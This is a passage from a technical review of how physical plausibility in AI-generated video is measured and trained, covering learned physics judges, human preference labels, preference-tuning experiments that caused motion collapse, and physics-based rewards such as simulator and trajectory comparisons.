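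With all three losses, PhyProbe's scores had a rank correlation of 0.29 with human physics scores in the *VideoPhy-2* data and 0.60 in the *VideoScore2* data. The *VideoScore2* test was easier because its clips came from the same prompts and generators as clips in the training set. When the developers left the *VideoScore2* ratings out of training, accuracy on those pairs dropped from 75.2% to 58.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. Leaving out the *VideoPhy-2* ratings lowered accuracy on that test from 66.1% to 58.3%. So much of what PhyProbe learned about generated clips seems specific to each set of clips and raters.

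Ties also complicate the comparison with older judges. Bansal and colleagues' judge gives whole-number scores, so it tied on 59% of the pairs from its own benchmark. The test counts every tie as an error, which left the judge with only 28.5% of all pairs right. It was right on 69% of the pairs it didn't tie, and breaking the ties at random would have given it an overall score of about 58%.

### Why a physics score predicts preferences

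PhyProbe also predicts which clips people prefer overall, although its developers did not train it on general preferences. Excluding ties, its choices matched people's on 71% of pairs in the MonetBench collection, 65% in Liu and colleagues' test set, and 63% in a set of clips from newer generators. The reward model that Liu and colleagues trained on preference labels scored 58%, 74% and 52% on the same three sets.

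The developers suggest that physical errors often occur alongside other faults, so physics is a large part of what people respond to. If people tend to reject clips with bad physics even when nobody asks about it, ordinary preference labels contain information about physics that preference tuning could use.

However, PhyProbe could get the same results by measuring picture quality, and its training data encourages this. One source labels visual artifacts as well as physical errors, and the *VideoScore2* ratings cover anything that looks weird. The comparisons with real footage also reward detecting any sign that a clip is generated. On Liu and colleagues' test set, PhyProbe predicted 63% of choices about visual quality and 66% of choices about motion quality. A score specific to physics should have a clearer advantage on motion, although raters often choose the same clip for both.

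The missing test would vary the physics while keeping the picture quality, scene, prompt and generator the same. According to *PhyProbe*, no existing benchmark with reliable human annotations allows this. For the falling ball, researchers could render one drop at normal gravity and another at half gravity, then make a blurred copy of each. A physics judge's scores should change with gravity but not with blur, while a picture-quality judge's scores would do the opposite. Asking people to choose between the same clips would show how much their preferences depend on physics and how much on picture quality.

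### A judge for robot video

Narrower questions and specialist raters might produce a better judge. In *WorldPhy*, Chu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried this with about 2,000 generated clips of robots handling objects. Four annotators with experience in robotics marked each clip as passing or failing on six physical criteria and on whether it followed the instruction. One criterion, support and motion dynamics, explicitly covers objects that fall too quickly or too slowly.

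The language model GPT-6 Astra then wrote reasons for the failures the annotators had marked. If it could not explain one, the annotators watched the clip again and either changed their answer or described the problem. This probably caught some false alarms, but it did little to catch errors the annotators had missed, because only marked failures got a second look.

After discarding items with wrong explanations, the researchers had more than 12,000 ratings. Their judge, WorldPhyReward, agreed with the annotators on 73.7% of 1,400 ratings held back for testing. Always answering "pass" would have matched them on 56%. An earlier version of the judge agreed on 66.8%. It tended to overlook subtle failures, so the researchers improved it by doubling the weight of failures in training.

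Agreement between the trained judge and human raters was lowest on support and motion dynamics, at 65.8%. Gemini 3.8 Flash did better on that criterion without special training, at 69.0%. Because the trained judge disagrees with human raters on about a third of these ratings, small differences between generators are hard to trust, such as the one between Seedance 2.0 (0.857) and Kling 3.0 (0.847).

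WorldPhyReward matched human ratings of the robot clips much more closely than judges trained on other kinds of video. Its total physics score had a correlation of 0.62 with the annotators' total, compared with 0.30 for He and colleagues' judge and 0.09 for Bansal and colleagues'. It predicted which clip people preferred in 39 of 50 pairs, and in 38 of 50 pairs from generators outside its training data. Chu and colleagues tested it only against human ratings and choices, so the results do not show whether it can detect a grasp that looks secure but would fail on a real robot.

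### How many frames the judge receives

Judges may have trouble with timing partly because they do not receive every frame. A judge can tell clip A from clip B by how long the ball stays in the air, and at low sampling rates that difference almost disappears. If sampling starts as the ball begins to fall, the three judges receive these numbers of frames with the ball above the floor:

| Judge | Frames per second | Clip A, 0.64 seconds | Clip B, 0.9 seconds |
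|---|---|---|---|
| VideoScore2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| WorldPhyReward | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| PhyProbe | 16 | 11 | 15 |

At two frames per second, the only sign of the slow fall is that the ball is higher in one frame. A judge can therefore miss the error even if every rater noticed it and the labels were perfect. Adding frames does not always help, however. In *Physion-Eval*, Gemini became worse at spotting glitches when it received more frames.

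### Human accuracy as a ceiling

*PhyMetric* (Meng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives existing vision-language models more specific questions instead of training a new judge. Each of its 1,115 scenes has eight yes-or-no questions, and the answer key comes from the scene's description, before anyone has seen a generated clip. If the judge's answer differs from the key, the generator loses a point. In one clip, an apple hovers below its branch. The judge correctly answers that the apple does not speed up, and the generator loses the point because a falling apple should speed up.

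When the researchers replaced each question with a general one about whether the clip showed the right physics, agreement with the answer key fell from 63–74% to 47–49%. They conclude that specific questions are necessary. But the key has four "yes" and four "no" answers for every scene, so a judge that gives the same answer to the general question all eight times will score 50%, however well it judges the clip.

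Correlation with human answers is a fairer comparison. Asking specific questions raised it from 0.12 to 0.22 for GPT-5.4 but lowered it from 0.19 to 0.17 for Qwen3.5-9B. Giving the judge a written account of the expected physics helped both models, but the highest correlation in any version of the test was only 0.29.

Fifty people with general science backgrounds answered the same questions for 100 of the scenes. Meng and colleagues treat the accuracy of these people's majority answers as the upper limit for automated judges when clips are visually ambiguous. This is reasonable if the clip doesn't contain enough information to answer the question, but people can also miss something that software could measure.

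Human accuracy does not limit how well a judge can assess physics. Suppose a question asks whether an apple keeps speeding up until it lands, and in the generated clip it stops speeding up halfway down. If most people don't notice, they answer "yes", which matches the answer key. Software that tracks the apple would correctly answer "no" and match the key less often than people do.

### Why tests against people are circular

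The same problem affects any judge that researchers test only against human ratings. Suppose raters see 100 clips, half of them physically correct. They accept all 50 correct clips and catch 30 of the 50 wrong ones. Three judges then rate the same clips:

| Judge | Agrees with the raters | Right about the physics |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the raters exactly | 100 | 80 |
| Catches every error and makes no mistakes | 80 | 100 |
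| Copies the raters but also rejects 20 correct clips | 80 | 60 |

The judge that copies human raters scores highest on agreement with people. The other two judges tie on that measure, even though one of them makes no errors and the other is the least accurate of the three.

This makes it hard to assess judges that do not learn from human ratings, such as the predictive video models that some developers use as rewards. In *PhyProbe*'s tests, one of these models agreed with people on only 46% of the *VideoPhy-2* pairs. It is impossible to tell from that figure alone whether the model was wrong about the physics or responding to errors that people had missed. There is clearer evidence of a problem in its results on pairs with the same first frame, where it correctly favoured the real clip only 33% of the time.

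A judge can pass tests on real videos by judging appearance alone, and tests on pairs of generated clips rely on people to say which has better physics. A better test would use generated clips whose errors researchers have measured, such as the clips of falling balls that Thozhiyoor and colleagues timed. Researchers could compare clips of similar picture quality and check whether a judge gives higher scores to those with effective gravity closer to 9.81 metres per second squared. None of the papers that introduce these judges reports such a test.

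## Experiments that train video models on human preferences

The most direct test of how preference tuning affects physics would be to time falling objects in a generator's clips before and after tuning it on human labels. No published study appears to have done this. Developers have instead measured whether people or automated judges prefer a generator's clips after tuning, and how tuning changes the amount of motion in them. These comparisons don't measure gravity, but they show that tuning can make a generator's clips almost motionless.

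### What raters judge under "motion quality"

To train their reward model, VideoReward, Liu and colleagues had 12 generators make 108,000 clips from 16,000 prompts. Annotators then compared the clips in 182,000 pairs. Three people judged each pair, and a reviewer settled any disagreement. The guidelines told annotators what to consider under each of the three criteria:

| Criterion | Points to consider |
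|---|---|
| Visual quality | Whether the image makes sense, how clear, detailed and attractive it is, and whether anything in it is disturbing |
| Motion quality | Stability between frames, agreement with physical laws, graceful movement, clean edges, movement that is easy to make out, and enough movement to avoid a still scene |
| Text alignment | Whether the subject, actions, surroundings, style and camera movement match the prompt |

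The guidelines mention physics only as one of six points under motion quality, which is one of three criteria. Annotators gave a single answer for motion quality, so the label doesn't show which point decided it. Liu and colleagues weighted the three criteria equally in the combined reward. If annotators also weighted the six points equally, physics would make up one-eighteenth of that reward, or about 6%.

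In the pair of falling balls, motion quality covers both clip A's flickering floorboards, which are a stability fault, and clip B's slow fall, which is a physics fault. An annotator who notices both faults could still choose clip B, and one who misses the slow fall has little reason to choose clip A. Clip A also loses on visual quality because it is grainy, and the clips tie on text alignment. Naming physics in the guidelines would therefore not be enough to ensure that annotators choose clip A, which has the correct physics.

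The design of the reward model also makes hidden properties harder to judge. Liu and colleagues' model computes the visual and motion scores without access to the prompt, so that the same clip doesn't get different motion scores with different prompts. This makes sense for most clips, but if the prompt says that the tea is as thick as molasses, only the text-alignment score can penalize a watery pour. The model also samples just two frames per second, like the judge that He and colleagues built, which gives it little information about how long a fall takes.

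### What tuning on these labels changed

Liu and colleagues used the reward model to tune a generator with 1 billion parameters, using a form of direct preference optimization. The reward model relabelled the training pairs to simulate human feedback, so the generator learned from the annotators' choices only indirectly, and the reward model's errors became part of the labels.

The reward model then scored the tuned generator's clip higher than the original generator's for motion quality 81% of the time on one set of prompts and 69% on another. For visual quality, the figures were 91% and 93%. Human evaluators also favoured the tuned generator. Its total score on VBench, an automated test of general video quality, rose only slightly, from 83.2 to 83.4.

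None of these results isolates physics. A clip can win on motion quality because objects fall at the right speed, the frames are steadier, or the movement looks more graceful.

The motion score can be misleading, as a failed version of the same experiment shows. In that version, the penalty for drifting from the original generator was weaker during the noisiest steps of generation. The tuned clips won 91% of the motion-quality comparisons, compared with 81% for the successful version, but they had visible artifacts and won only 28% of the text-alignment comparisons. Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the reward rises while the videos get worse. They also found that too much tuning damaged the clips even with the better method.

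Developers keep using such scores partly because they have few alternatives. Li and colleagues point out that reliable supervision for motion over time is scarce and expensive, so developers turn to automatic measures and learned judges that can introduce their own biases.

### Human feedback in a commercial model

*Seedance 2.0* (2026), ByteDance's technical report on its commercial video model, states that the model's motion follows real-world laws throughout generation. The evidence is evaluation scores and public votes. On a five-point scale, the motion score for prompts about physical feedback rose from 1.69 with the previous model to 3.46, and the score for physical phenomena from 2.23 to 3.38.

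Both scores were higher than those of every competitor tested, but they were also among the new model's five lowest across 30 categories. Its average for motion was 3.75. The samples seem to have been small, since the published averages are consistent with about 13 clips in each of the two categories. The new model also has a different architecture, so the gains can't be credited to human feedback.

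ByteDance did use one set of human judgments to improve the model. Evaluators tried to tell the model's clips from real ones, and the results informed what the company calls its aesthetic tuning. Shi and colleagues found that people often recognise generated clips by their textures, so judgments like these can make generated video look more real without correcting its physics.

The public votes have a similar limitation, because they record which clip users prefer but not how much physics influenced the choice. On Arena, a website where users choose between clips from two unnamed models, Seedance 2.0 ranked first for text-to-video in April 2026. Its 79-point lead implies that it would beat the runner-up in about 61% of comparisons.

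### Before-and-after scores on physics tests

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Fine-grained Preference Optimization for Physically Plausible Video Generation*, did test a generator's physics before and after tuning. They introduce a method called PhysHPO and compare it with existing ones, including ordinary direct preference optimization. According to their text, the existing methods brought minimal or even negative gains on three physics benchmarks. Their table of results has only two physics benchmarks, alongside VBench:

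| Generator | VideoPhy, all scenes | VideoPhy, solids with fluids | PhyGenBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-2B, untuned | 18.6% | 21.9% | 0.39 |
| CogVideoX-2B, ordinary DPO | 19.2% | 19.2% | 0.46 |
| CogVideoX-5B, untuned | 39.6% | 53.1% | 0.45 |
| CogVideoX-5B, ordinary DPO | 41.3% | 50.0% | 0.54 |

The VideoPhy figures are the share of clips that both match the prompt and are judged physically plausible. With 344 prompts, the larger generator's gain of 1.7 percentage points is about six clips, but both generators got worse at scenes where solids interact with fluids. The gains on PhyGenBench were larger, so "minimal or negative" is too harsh for the overall results.

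These results don't show the effect of training on human preferences, however, because no rater chose between the clips. In every training pair, the winner was a real video and the loser was a clip from the generator. Software also selected the roughly 21,000 real videos. Vision-language models removed footage that wasn't real, and a language model searched the captions for physical events. An automated judge from the *VideoPhy* project then scored the tuned generators on both benchmarks, so the results don't reflect errors that this judge can't detect.

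Using real videos as winners avoids the main weakness of preference labels, which is that raters can vote for incorrect physics, such as a ball that falls too slowly. A real ball falls at the right speed, unless the recording is in slow motion. But real and generated videos differ in many other ways, so a generator can learn to imitate the textures of real footage without learning how things fall.

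PhysHPO tries to focus training on motion by also comparing the two clips' optical flow, which records how each part of the picture moves but not its colour or texture. For the larger generator, adding this comparison raised the VideoPhy score from 43.6% to 45.1%. The complete method reached 45.9%, which is higher than ordinary DPO, though again only according to the automated judge.

### Motion lost with labels straight from people

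Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025), in *DenseDPO*, come closer to the missing experiment. They had people choose between pairs of five-second clips made from 30,000 prompts, which left about 10,000 pairs after they removed ties. They then tuned the generator directly on these choices, without a reward model. They also tested a method of their own, called DenseDPO, that changes how the pairs and labels are made. The results on 419 prompts about people in motion were:

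| Automated measure | Untuned | Ordinary DPO | DenseDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of movement (dynamic degree) | 83.7 | 72.6 | 84.7 |
| Smoothness of motion | 93.6 | 97.4 | 97.3 |
| Consistency over time | 0.154 | 0.239 | 0.232 |
| Visual quality | 0.112 | 0.172 | 0.179 |

Ordinary tuning improved every measure except the amount of movement. On another set of 128 prompts, which included physical phenomena, the movement score (dynamic degree) fell from 84.2 to 80.3. In one example, the untuned generator gave a dancer deformed limbs. Tuning corrected the limbs but left the dancer almost still.

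Wu and colleagues trace the loss to the pairs that raters saw. Two clips generated from different random noise often move very differently. One may be nearly static but clean, while the other shows the requested action with flicker or distorted limbs. Raters can see that the clean clip hardly moves, but they tend to choose it because its picture quality matters more to them than the missing action. This matches the theoretical prediction that tuning makes slow movement more common if slow clips have fewer visible glitches.

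DenseDPO changes the pairs so that raters no longer face this choice. The researchers make two noisy copies of a real video, adding a large amount of different noise to each, and have the generator remove the noise. Both resulting clips keep roughly the motion of the real video and differ mainly in local detail. Raters then label each second separately. In more than 60% of pairs, each clip was better at some point, which a single label for the whole pair would have hidden.

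Randomly reversing 40% of the one-second labels lowered visual quality on the 128 prompts from 0.376 to 0.250, but lowered dynamic degree only from 85.4 to 84.3. Ordinary pairs with unaltered labels had reduced dynamic degree to 80.3. The random mistakes had little effect on motion because they favoured movement as often as stillness. The raters' consistent preference for clean clips reduced motion more, even though each of their choices was reasonable.

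If a DenseDPO pair showed a falling ball, both clips would follow the same real fall, and the ball should land at about the same time in each. Raters could then choose the sharper picture without also favoring a slower fall. But such pairs would show little about which speed is right, so the method seems better suited to preserving a generator's timing than to correcting it. Wu and colleagues did not measure whether objects in the tuned clips moved at the right speed.

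### Motion lost without human raters

Motion collapse also happens when people play little or no part in the tuning. Su, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, trained a reward model, froze it, and tuned a small version of the generator Wan 2.1 to score well. They checked the generator at three points:

| Tuning steps | Reward | Dynamic degree | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.1 | 67.9 |
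| 500 | 0.673 | 54.2 | 67.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.8 | 64.2 |

The dynamic degree here is the share of 72 test clips with enough movement to count as moving. That number fell from 49 to 20 while the reward kept rising.

The reward model learned from pairs of clips in the VideoDPO collection. According to Chen and colleagues, VideoDPO takes its clips from the generator it aims to improve and ranks them with an automatic score. Su and colleagues instead describe the clips as real videos, so the origin of the labels is not entirely clear. The labels probably did not come from human raters, though, so the collapse is poor evidence about what people prefer.

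The reward model's scores are also direct evidence that it was at fault. After 500 steps of tuning, it scored generated clips higher than real videos, with averages of 0.753 and 0.554. Su and colleagues explain that tuning had led the generator to produce clips unlike any in the reward model's training data, and that a high score for such clips no longer meant good video.

The damage varied between runs. In another run with a frozen reward model, dynamic degree was almost unchanged after 500 steps, but image quality fell from 67.9 to 60.0. Both runs included a term that kept the generator close to real data. Without it, the clips began to blur after about 15 steps and had collapsed completely by step 100.

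To prevent this, CORE keeps retraining the reward model on the generator's latest clips, with preferred videos as a reference. Christiano and colleagues collected new human labels during training for a similar reason, but CORE needs no new labels. In the main results, CORE raised dynamic degree to 86.7 and the physics score on VBench-2.0, an automated benchmark, from 60.0 to 61.0. A different method, which trains the same generator to produce clips in fewer steps, scored 63.1 on physics. So preventing motion collapse did not improve physics much, at least on this benchmark.

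### Whether the fault lies with people or with the reward model

*Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* tests people and reward models on the same clips. A video editing model changes an existing video, for example by giving a walking person different clothes, and the person should keep walking. The researchers removed some of the motion from edited clips by keeping only every second or fourth frame and repeating it to fill the gap. They asked 25 raters which version better carried out the editing instruction.

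Raters who had a preference chose the original 96% of the time over clips that kept only every second frame, and 98% of the time over clips that kept only every fourth. They also rejected every clip in which the motion came from a different video. Across all these comparisons, the motion-quality score from the reward model VideoReward agreed with the majority of raters only 23% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. Its overall score agreed 53% of the time. VideoScore, an earlier reward model from the *VideoScore2* project that also learned from human ratings, agreed 46% of the time.

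In this test, the error clearly came from the reward models. VideoReward's guidelines even told annotators to mark down still scenes. One possible explanation is that the annotators compared clips from different generators, and the stiller clips were often cleaner. A reward model trained on their choices could associate stillness with quality and give a high score to a frozen clip that is no cleaner than the original. Sampling only two frames per second could explain why a reward model misses short pauses, but not why it prefers them.

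The researchers also tuned two video models to see whether these faulty scores affect training. They measured motion with optical flow:

| Reward used for tuning | Learned from people? | Change in motion, UniVideo | Change in motion, CogVideoX-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combination of automatic measures | No | −61% | +19% |
| Optical-flow consistency | No | −35% | −88% |
| VideoScore | Yes | −21% | −42% |
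| The researchers' motion-aware model | Partly | +1% | +9% |

The 61% loss therefore came from a reward with no human labels in it. The combined reward measured how well a clip followed the instruction, preserved the source video and stayed consistent from frame to frame. A frozen clip is perfectly consistent, so the consistency measure encouraged stillness. The 61% figure covers only clips that originally had real motion, and judging by the reported significance test, these came from only six source videos. Across all the clips, the loss was 28%. With the other video model, the same reward increased motion.

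VideoScore reduced motion in both models, so learning from human ratings doesn't prevent the problem. The motion-aware reward model largely avoided it. This model learned first from human ratings, then from pairs of clips that trained it to prefer the original to a copy with frozen or artificially shaken frames. These pairs need no rater because the researchers know which clip they altered.

A loss of optical flow does not show whether the remaining motion is physically correct. If the 61% loss came entirely from slower motion, objects would move at 39% of their former speed and effective gravity would fall to 15% of its earlier value. If instead people stood still while everything else moved normally, effective gravity would not change.

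Together, this study and Wu and colleagues' experiment suggest that people notice and dislike missing motion, but will accept it in exchange for a cleaner picture. Raters in this study preferred the original clips to versions with repeated frames, which had less motion but the same picture quality. Wu and colleagues' raters favoured clips with less motion, but in the ordinary pairs they compared, the stiller clip was often cleaner.

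Repeated frames also make a clip jerky, which is easier to notice than a fall that is smooth but too slow. The editing study did include smoothly slowed clips, made by playing each edit at one-fifth speed and blending neighbouring frames. A ball in such a clip would fall with one twenty-fifth of its original effective gravity. VideoReward's motion-quality score was higher for the original than for the slowed clip only 11% of the time, compared with 74% for VideoScore and 95% for the motion-aware model. The human trial did not include these slowed clips, so it can't show whether raters would have rejected them too.

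## Experiments that train video models on physical measurements

Developers can also tune a generator with a physical reward computed from measured motion, a simulator or a predictive model rather than learned from preference labels. Such a reward could favour clip A over clip B because its ball lands after 0.64 seconds, even if the picture is grainy. Li and colleagues sort these methods by their source of supervision, from quantities that software can check to learned judges. Most of the published experiments improved the motion they measured, but several also reduced the amount of movement, as preference tuning can.

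### Comparing falls with a simulation

*PISA Experiments* (Li, Michel and colleagues, 2025) trained the video model Open-Sora to generate video of an object falling, starting from a picture of it in mid-air. The model first learned to imitate 5,000 simulated drops, each two seconds long. The researchers then added a reward that compared each generated clip with a simulation of the same scene. They tried three versions of the reward: one measured how much the object's outlines in the two clips overlapped, one compared the clips' optical flow, and one compared how far each part of the scene was from the camera.

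Software can calculate how a small change in any pixel would change these rewards. So the researchers could trace that effect back through every denoising step and adjust the generator directly, without ranking groups of clips as GRPO does.

They tested the results on 361 recordings of real drops:

| Version of Open-Sora | Error in the object's position | Overlap with the real object |
|---|---|---|
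| Untuned | 0.175 | 0.069 |
| Trained on simulated drops | 0.076 | 0.139 |
| Outline reward added | 0.075 | 0.142 |
| Optical-flow reward added | 0.067 | 0.136 |
| Depth reward added | 0.067 | 0.129 |

Most of the improvement came from imitating the simulation. The rewards then had smaller effects that depended on what they measured. The outline reward improved the overlap, while the other two improved the position. Seven other models, including OpenAI's first Sora, had position errors of at least 0.138.

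Open-Sora's earlier training on ordinary video also helped, since a network that started from random values did worse after training on the same drops. Similarly, the 100-clip gravity adapter seemed to draw on something the generator had already learned.

Training on simulated drops probably carried over to real scenes partly because the researchers had matched the camera's height and distance to the recordings. Outside the range of heights and distances used in training, the average error in fall time rose from 0.09 to 0.19 seconds, which is large compared with the 0.26-second difference between clips A and B.

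Another fault is visible only across many clips. A single picture doesn't fix how far away an object is, so the same picture can show a short drop nearby or a longer one further off. After training Open-Sora on more varied scenes, the researchers generated 128 clips from each of 50 pictures. Individual falls matched some possible height and distance, but the distribution of fall times was wrong for all 50 pictures. Neither a rater who compares two clips at a time nor a reward that scores each clip separately could detect this.

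### Rewarding constant acceleration

*What about gravity in video generation?* (Le, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduces NewtonRewards, which checks a clip against a law of motion. It covers free fall, horizontal throws, upward throws, and sliding down or up a ramp. In all five motions, the object's acceleration should stay constant until it hits something. The researchers trained Open-Sora on 50,000 simulated clips of these motions, then tuned it with two penalties.

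The researchers estimate velocity from optical flow. The camera and background are still, so any movement should belong to the object. If $\phi_t$ is the movement between frame $t$ and the next, the kinematic penalty is

$$R_{\text{kinematic}} = \left\|\phi_{t+1} - 2\phi_t + \phi_{t-1}\right\|^2$$

The penalty is zero when the velocity changes by the same amount at every step. If a ball moves 4, 6 and 8 pixels in three successive steps, the expression inside the bars is 8 − 12 + 4 = 0. If the ball moves 4, 6 and 11 pixels instead, the expression is 11 − 12 + 4 = 3 and the penalty is 9.

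At half the gravity, the ball would move 2, 3 and 4 pixels, and the kinematic penalty would also be zero, so it can't detect the slow fall in clip B. A ball that hangs in the air gets no penalty either.

The other penalty is meant to represent mass. A pretrained video encoder, V-JEPA 2, turns each frame of the generated clip and of a matching simulation into numerical features, and the penalty is the squared difference between the two sets of features. Le and colleagues reason that an object's appearance is related to its material and so to its mass. But the encoder can't measure mass, since a hollow steel ball and a solid one can look identical. In practice, the penalty keeps the object in the picture. It may also discourage wrong timing, because it compares the two clips frame by frame.

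Without the mass penalty, average speed fell by two-thirds, and some objects disappeared. The generator had reduced the kinematic penalty by removing motion instead of correcting it. Even with both penalties, average speed fell by 30%. Some of the lost movement may have been jitter, because velocities also became closer to those in the simulation.

Le and colleagues compared NewtonRewards with the three PISA rewards, starting from the same trained version of Open-Sora. A minus sign means that an error became smaller:

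| Reward | Position error | Velocity error | Acceleration error | Average improvement on five measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewtonRewards | −12.4% | −5.9% | −8.5% | 9.8% |
| NewtonRewards without the mass penalty | −3.9% | −2.0% | −23.8% | 8.1% |
| PISA, optical flow | −5.1% | +0.3% | −18.1% | 7.6% |
| PISA, outline | +0.1% | +0.1% | −0.9% | 0.7% |
| PISA, depth | −1.7% | +3.0% | +4.2% | 0.4% |

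The version that made objects vanish had the lowest acceleration error and nearly the best average. A developer who looked only at these scores could have missed the vanishing objects, just as one who looks only at a learned reward can miss motion collapse.

NewtonRewards improved all five kinds of motion, with gains of up to 12.7% for upward throws and 11.7% for sliding up a ramp. The PISA rewards were less consistent. The optical-flow reward, for example, helped a lot with free fall and upward throws but made sliding down a ramp much worse.

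NewtonRewards also improved results for faster throws, higher drops and steeper ramps than those in training, by an average of 8.6%. But the acceleration error in these unfamiliar scenes was still 55% higher than it had been in familiar scenes before the reward was added.

On the 361 real drops, NewtonRewards reduced the errors in position, velocity and acceleration by only 1 to 2%. The position error was still 0.170, compared with 0.067 for the best PISA versions on the same recordings. The two groups gave their models different inputs and used different simulations, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. But the large gap suggests that making the simulation resemble real footage may matter more than the choice of reward.

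### Tracking objects through a collision

Acceleration changes suddenly when objects collide, so even a physically correct collision would break the constant-acceleration rule. *PhysRVG* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) instead compares each object's path with its path in a reference video. It covers collisions, pendulums, free fall and rolling. A person marks the object in the first frame, and software tracks it through both videos. The generator receives the first five frames, and GRPO training rewards it for keeping the object close to the reference path.

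With this reward alone, the generator tended to produce simple straight-line motion without collisions. The researchers then gave more weight to the frames around a sudden change in acceleration, to increase the penalty for missing a collision.

After tuning, the average distance from the correct path was 15 pixels, compared with 113 for MAGI-1, which also continues a video from several frames. The tuned model had an advantage in this comparison because MAGI-1 had no special training on these motions. The gap was smaller on the automated physics score from *VideoPhy-2*, where the tuned model scored 0.44 and MAGI-1 scored 0.38.

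### Putting generated people into a simulator

Human movement is harder to check than a falling ball because the body has many joints and produces its own forces. *PHYMOTION* (2026) presents a reward, PhyMotion, that estimates a person's three-dimensional pose in each frame and transfers the motion to a humanoid figure in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The figure has realistic masses and joint limits, so the simulator can calculate the forces the motion would require.

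The reward is the average of three scores:

- **Body movement** covers joints that turn too fast or too far, and body parts that pass through each other.
- **Contact** covers feet that slide, float or sink into the ground, and loss of balance.
- **Forces** covers excessive forces at the joints or the ground, and unusually high effort.

In one clip, a baseball pitch looks reasonable, but the simulator shows that the joints would need implausibly large forces. A rater might feel that something is wrong but could not calculate those forces.

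The researchers tuned two small generators derived from Wan using PhyMotion, a physical reward. The share of clips with substantial movement fell by 35% in the first and 55% in the second. When they instead tuned the first generator on the motion-quality score from VideoReward, a model trained on people's choices, that share fell by only 10%.

The reward may encourage cautious movement. It counts a loss of balance whenever the body's centre of mass isn't above the area supported by the feet, but people pass through such positions when they walk or run normally. The penalty for effort could also discourage vigorous movement that a real person could perform.

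The researchers checked whether the first generator was avoiding difficult actions. The share of clips that fully showed the requested action, as rated by the language model Gemini, rose from 13.9% to 21.5%. Three people also judged the pace of 500 clips. The share they found too slow rose from 3% to 8%, but the share they found too fast or jittery fell from 10% to 4%, so some of the lost movement was probably jitter. In a few failures, the generator suppressed or simplified a hard action.

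The pose estimate can also hide errors, because the software fits a normal human body to the picture and may leave an extra arm out of the reconstruction. In a test with 50 badly distorted and 50 clean clips, PhyMotion still ranked a random clean clip above a random distorted one 91% of the time, probably because severe distortions also disturb the estimated motion. But the paper recommends using the reward alongside checks of visual quality.

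### Real footage as the preferred example

*RDPO* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gets its physical signal from real footage without measuring the motion in it. As in DenseDPO, the generator removes noise from a noisy copy of a real video, so the resulting clip keeps some of the original motion. Here that clip automatically becomes the winner of a pair, and the loser is a clip that the generator makes from pure noise. Direct preference optimization then trains the generator on these pairs as if a person had chosen the winners.

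The generator now makes both clips in a pair, so their textures are similar, which reduces a problem with the real videos that Chen and colleagues used as winners. The winning clip of the falling ball should roughly follow a real fall. But the generator repeats 42 of its 50 denoising steps in the first round of training, so the noise may erase fine details of timing.

The researchers tested the method on LTX-Video, a generator with 2 billion parameters, and compared it with human labels:

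| Training | Physics-IQ score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.40 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on real videos | 24.63 |
| 1,000 pairs labelled by experts | 24.70 |
| 8,000 automatic pairs | 24.71 |
| 8,000 automatic pairs and supervised fine-tuning | 25.21 |

Qian and colleagues conclude that their method beats human labels, but it does so only when combined with supervised fine-tuning. On their own, the 8,000 automatic pairs did no better than the 1,000 human ones, though the human pairs took about ten times as long to label. Two more rounds of training raised the score to 25.66 out of 100, still a small gain.

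The researchers also asked people which clip in each automatically labeled pair had better physics. People agreed with the label more often when the clip marked as better stayed closer to the original footage. The pairs seem to have been more reliable when the researchers added less noise.

### Scoring clips by prediction error

A predictive model can score a clip by how well it predicts what happens next. SPAR and Proprio both use prediction errors to choose or refine clips, but neither trains the generator. Their results show whether such scores can identify better physics, but they don't show what would happen if a generator were trained against those scores for thousands of steps.

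Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPAR*, use V-JEPA 2, which takes eight frames and predicts the features of the next eight. An earlier method, WMReward, prefers the clip with the smallest prediction error. But a clip can be easy to predict because its scenery is simple or because little happens. SPAR therefore repeats individual frames from the clip to make still versions of it, and compares the errors:

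$$B = E_{\text{still}} - E_{\text{video}}$$

Suppose a prompt asks for tearing paper. In one clip the paper barely moves, and the error is 0.17 for the still version and 0.20 for the video. In another clip the paper tears, and the errors are 0.25 and 0.26. WMReward would choose the first clip because its video has the lower error. The basic version of SPAR subtracts the video's error from the still version's and chooses the clip with the higher result, so it would choose the second clip, which scores −0.01 against −0.03 for the first.

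A completely still clip is identical to its still version, so it would score zero and beat both. The correction removes the advantage of simple scenery but may not remove that of stillness. The full method adds terms for local errors and for changes over time.

The researchers used SPAR to select one of three clips from the generator MiniMax-H3. On Physics-IQ Verified, its choices scored 44.5, compared with 42.9 for WMReward and 40.6 for random selection. In one scene with a rotating statue, WMReward chose a nearly still clip while SPAR chose one in which the statue turned. However, selection can't correct an error that all the candidates share, such as a ball that falls too slowly in all three clips.

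Hassan, Messaoud and colleagues (2026), in *Proprio*, use the generator to score its own clips. They add noise $\epsilon$ to a finished clip $z_0$ and measure how well the generator predicts the direction from the clip to the noise:

$$\ell_t = \left\|\hat{v}_\theta(z_t, t, c) - (\epsilon - z_0)\right\|^2$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy clip at noise level $t$, $c$ is the prompt or starting picture, and $\hat{v}_\theta$ is the generator's prediction. A low error means the clip fits the patterns the generator learned in training. The researchers average the error over several noise levels and can give more weight to moving parts of the picture. In a small test that paired real videos with generated clips containing a physical failure, the real video had the lower error in 82% of pairs.

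For a fast version of Wan 2.2, they chose the clip with the lowest error out of eight and then adjusted its starting noise to reduce the error further. This raised the Physics-IQ score from 32.2 to 37.5. But the method depends on the physics the generator has already learned. Thozhiyoor and colleagues found that several versions of Wan usually make objects fall too slowly. If a generator has learned to make objects fall too slowly, a clip of a slow fall could have a low error.

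### Whether people preferred the results

Several of these studies also asked people to judge the clips:

| Method | Human test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PhyMotion | 1,487 comparisons among seven models | Ratings imply that the tuned generator beats its original about 60% of the time |
| RDPO | Comparisons of a larger generator before and after tuning | People preferred the tuned version on all four criteria, most clearly on physics |
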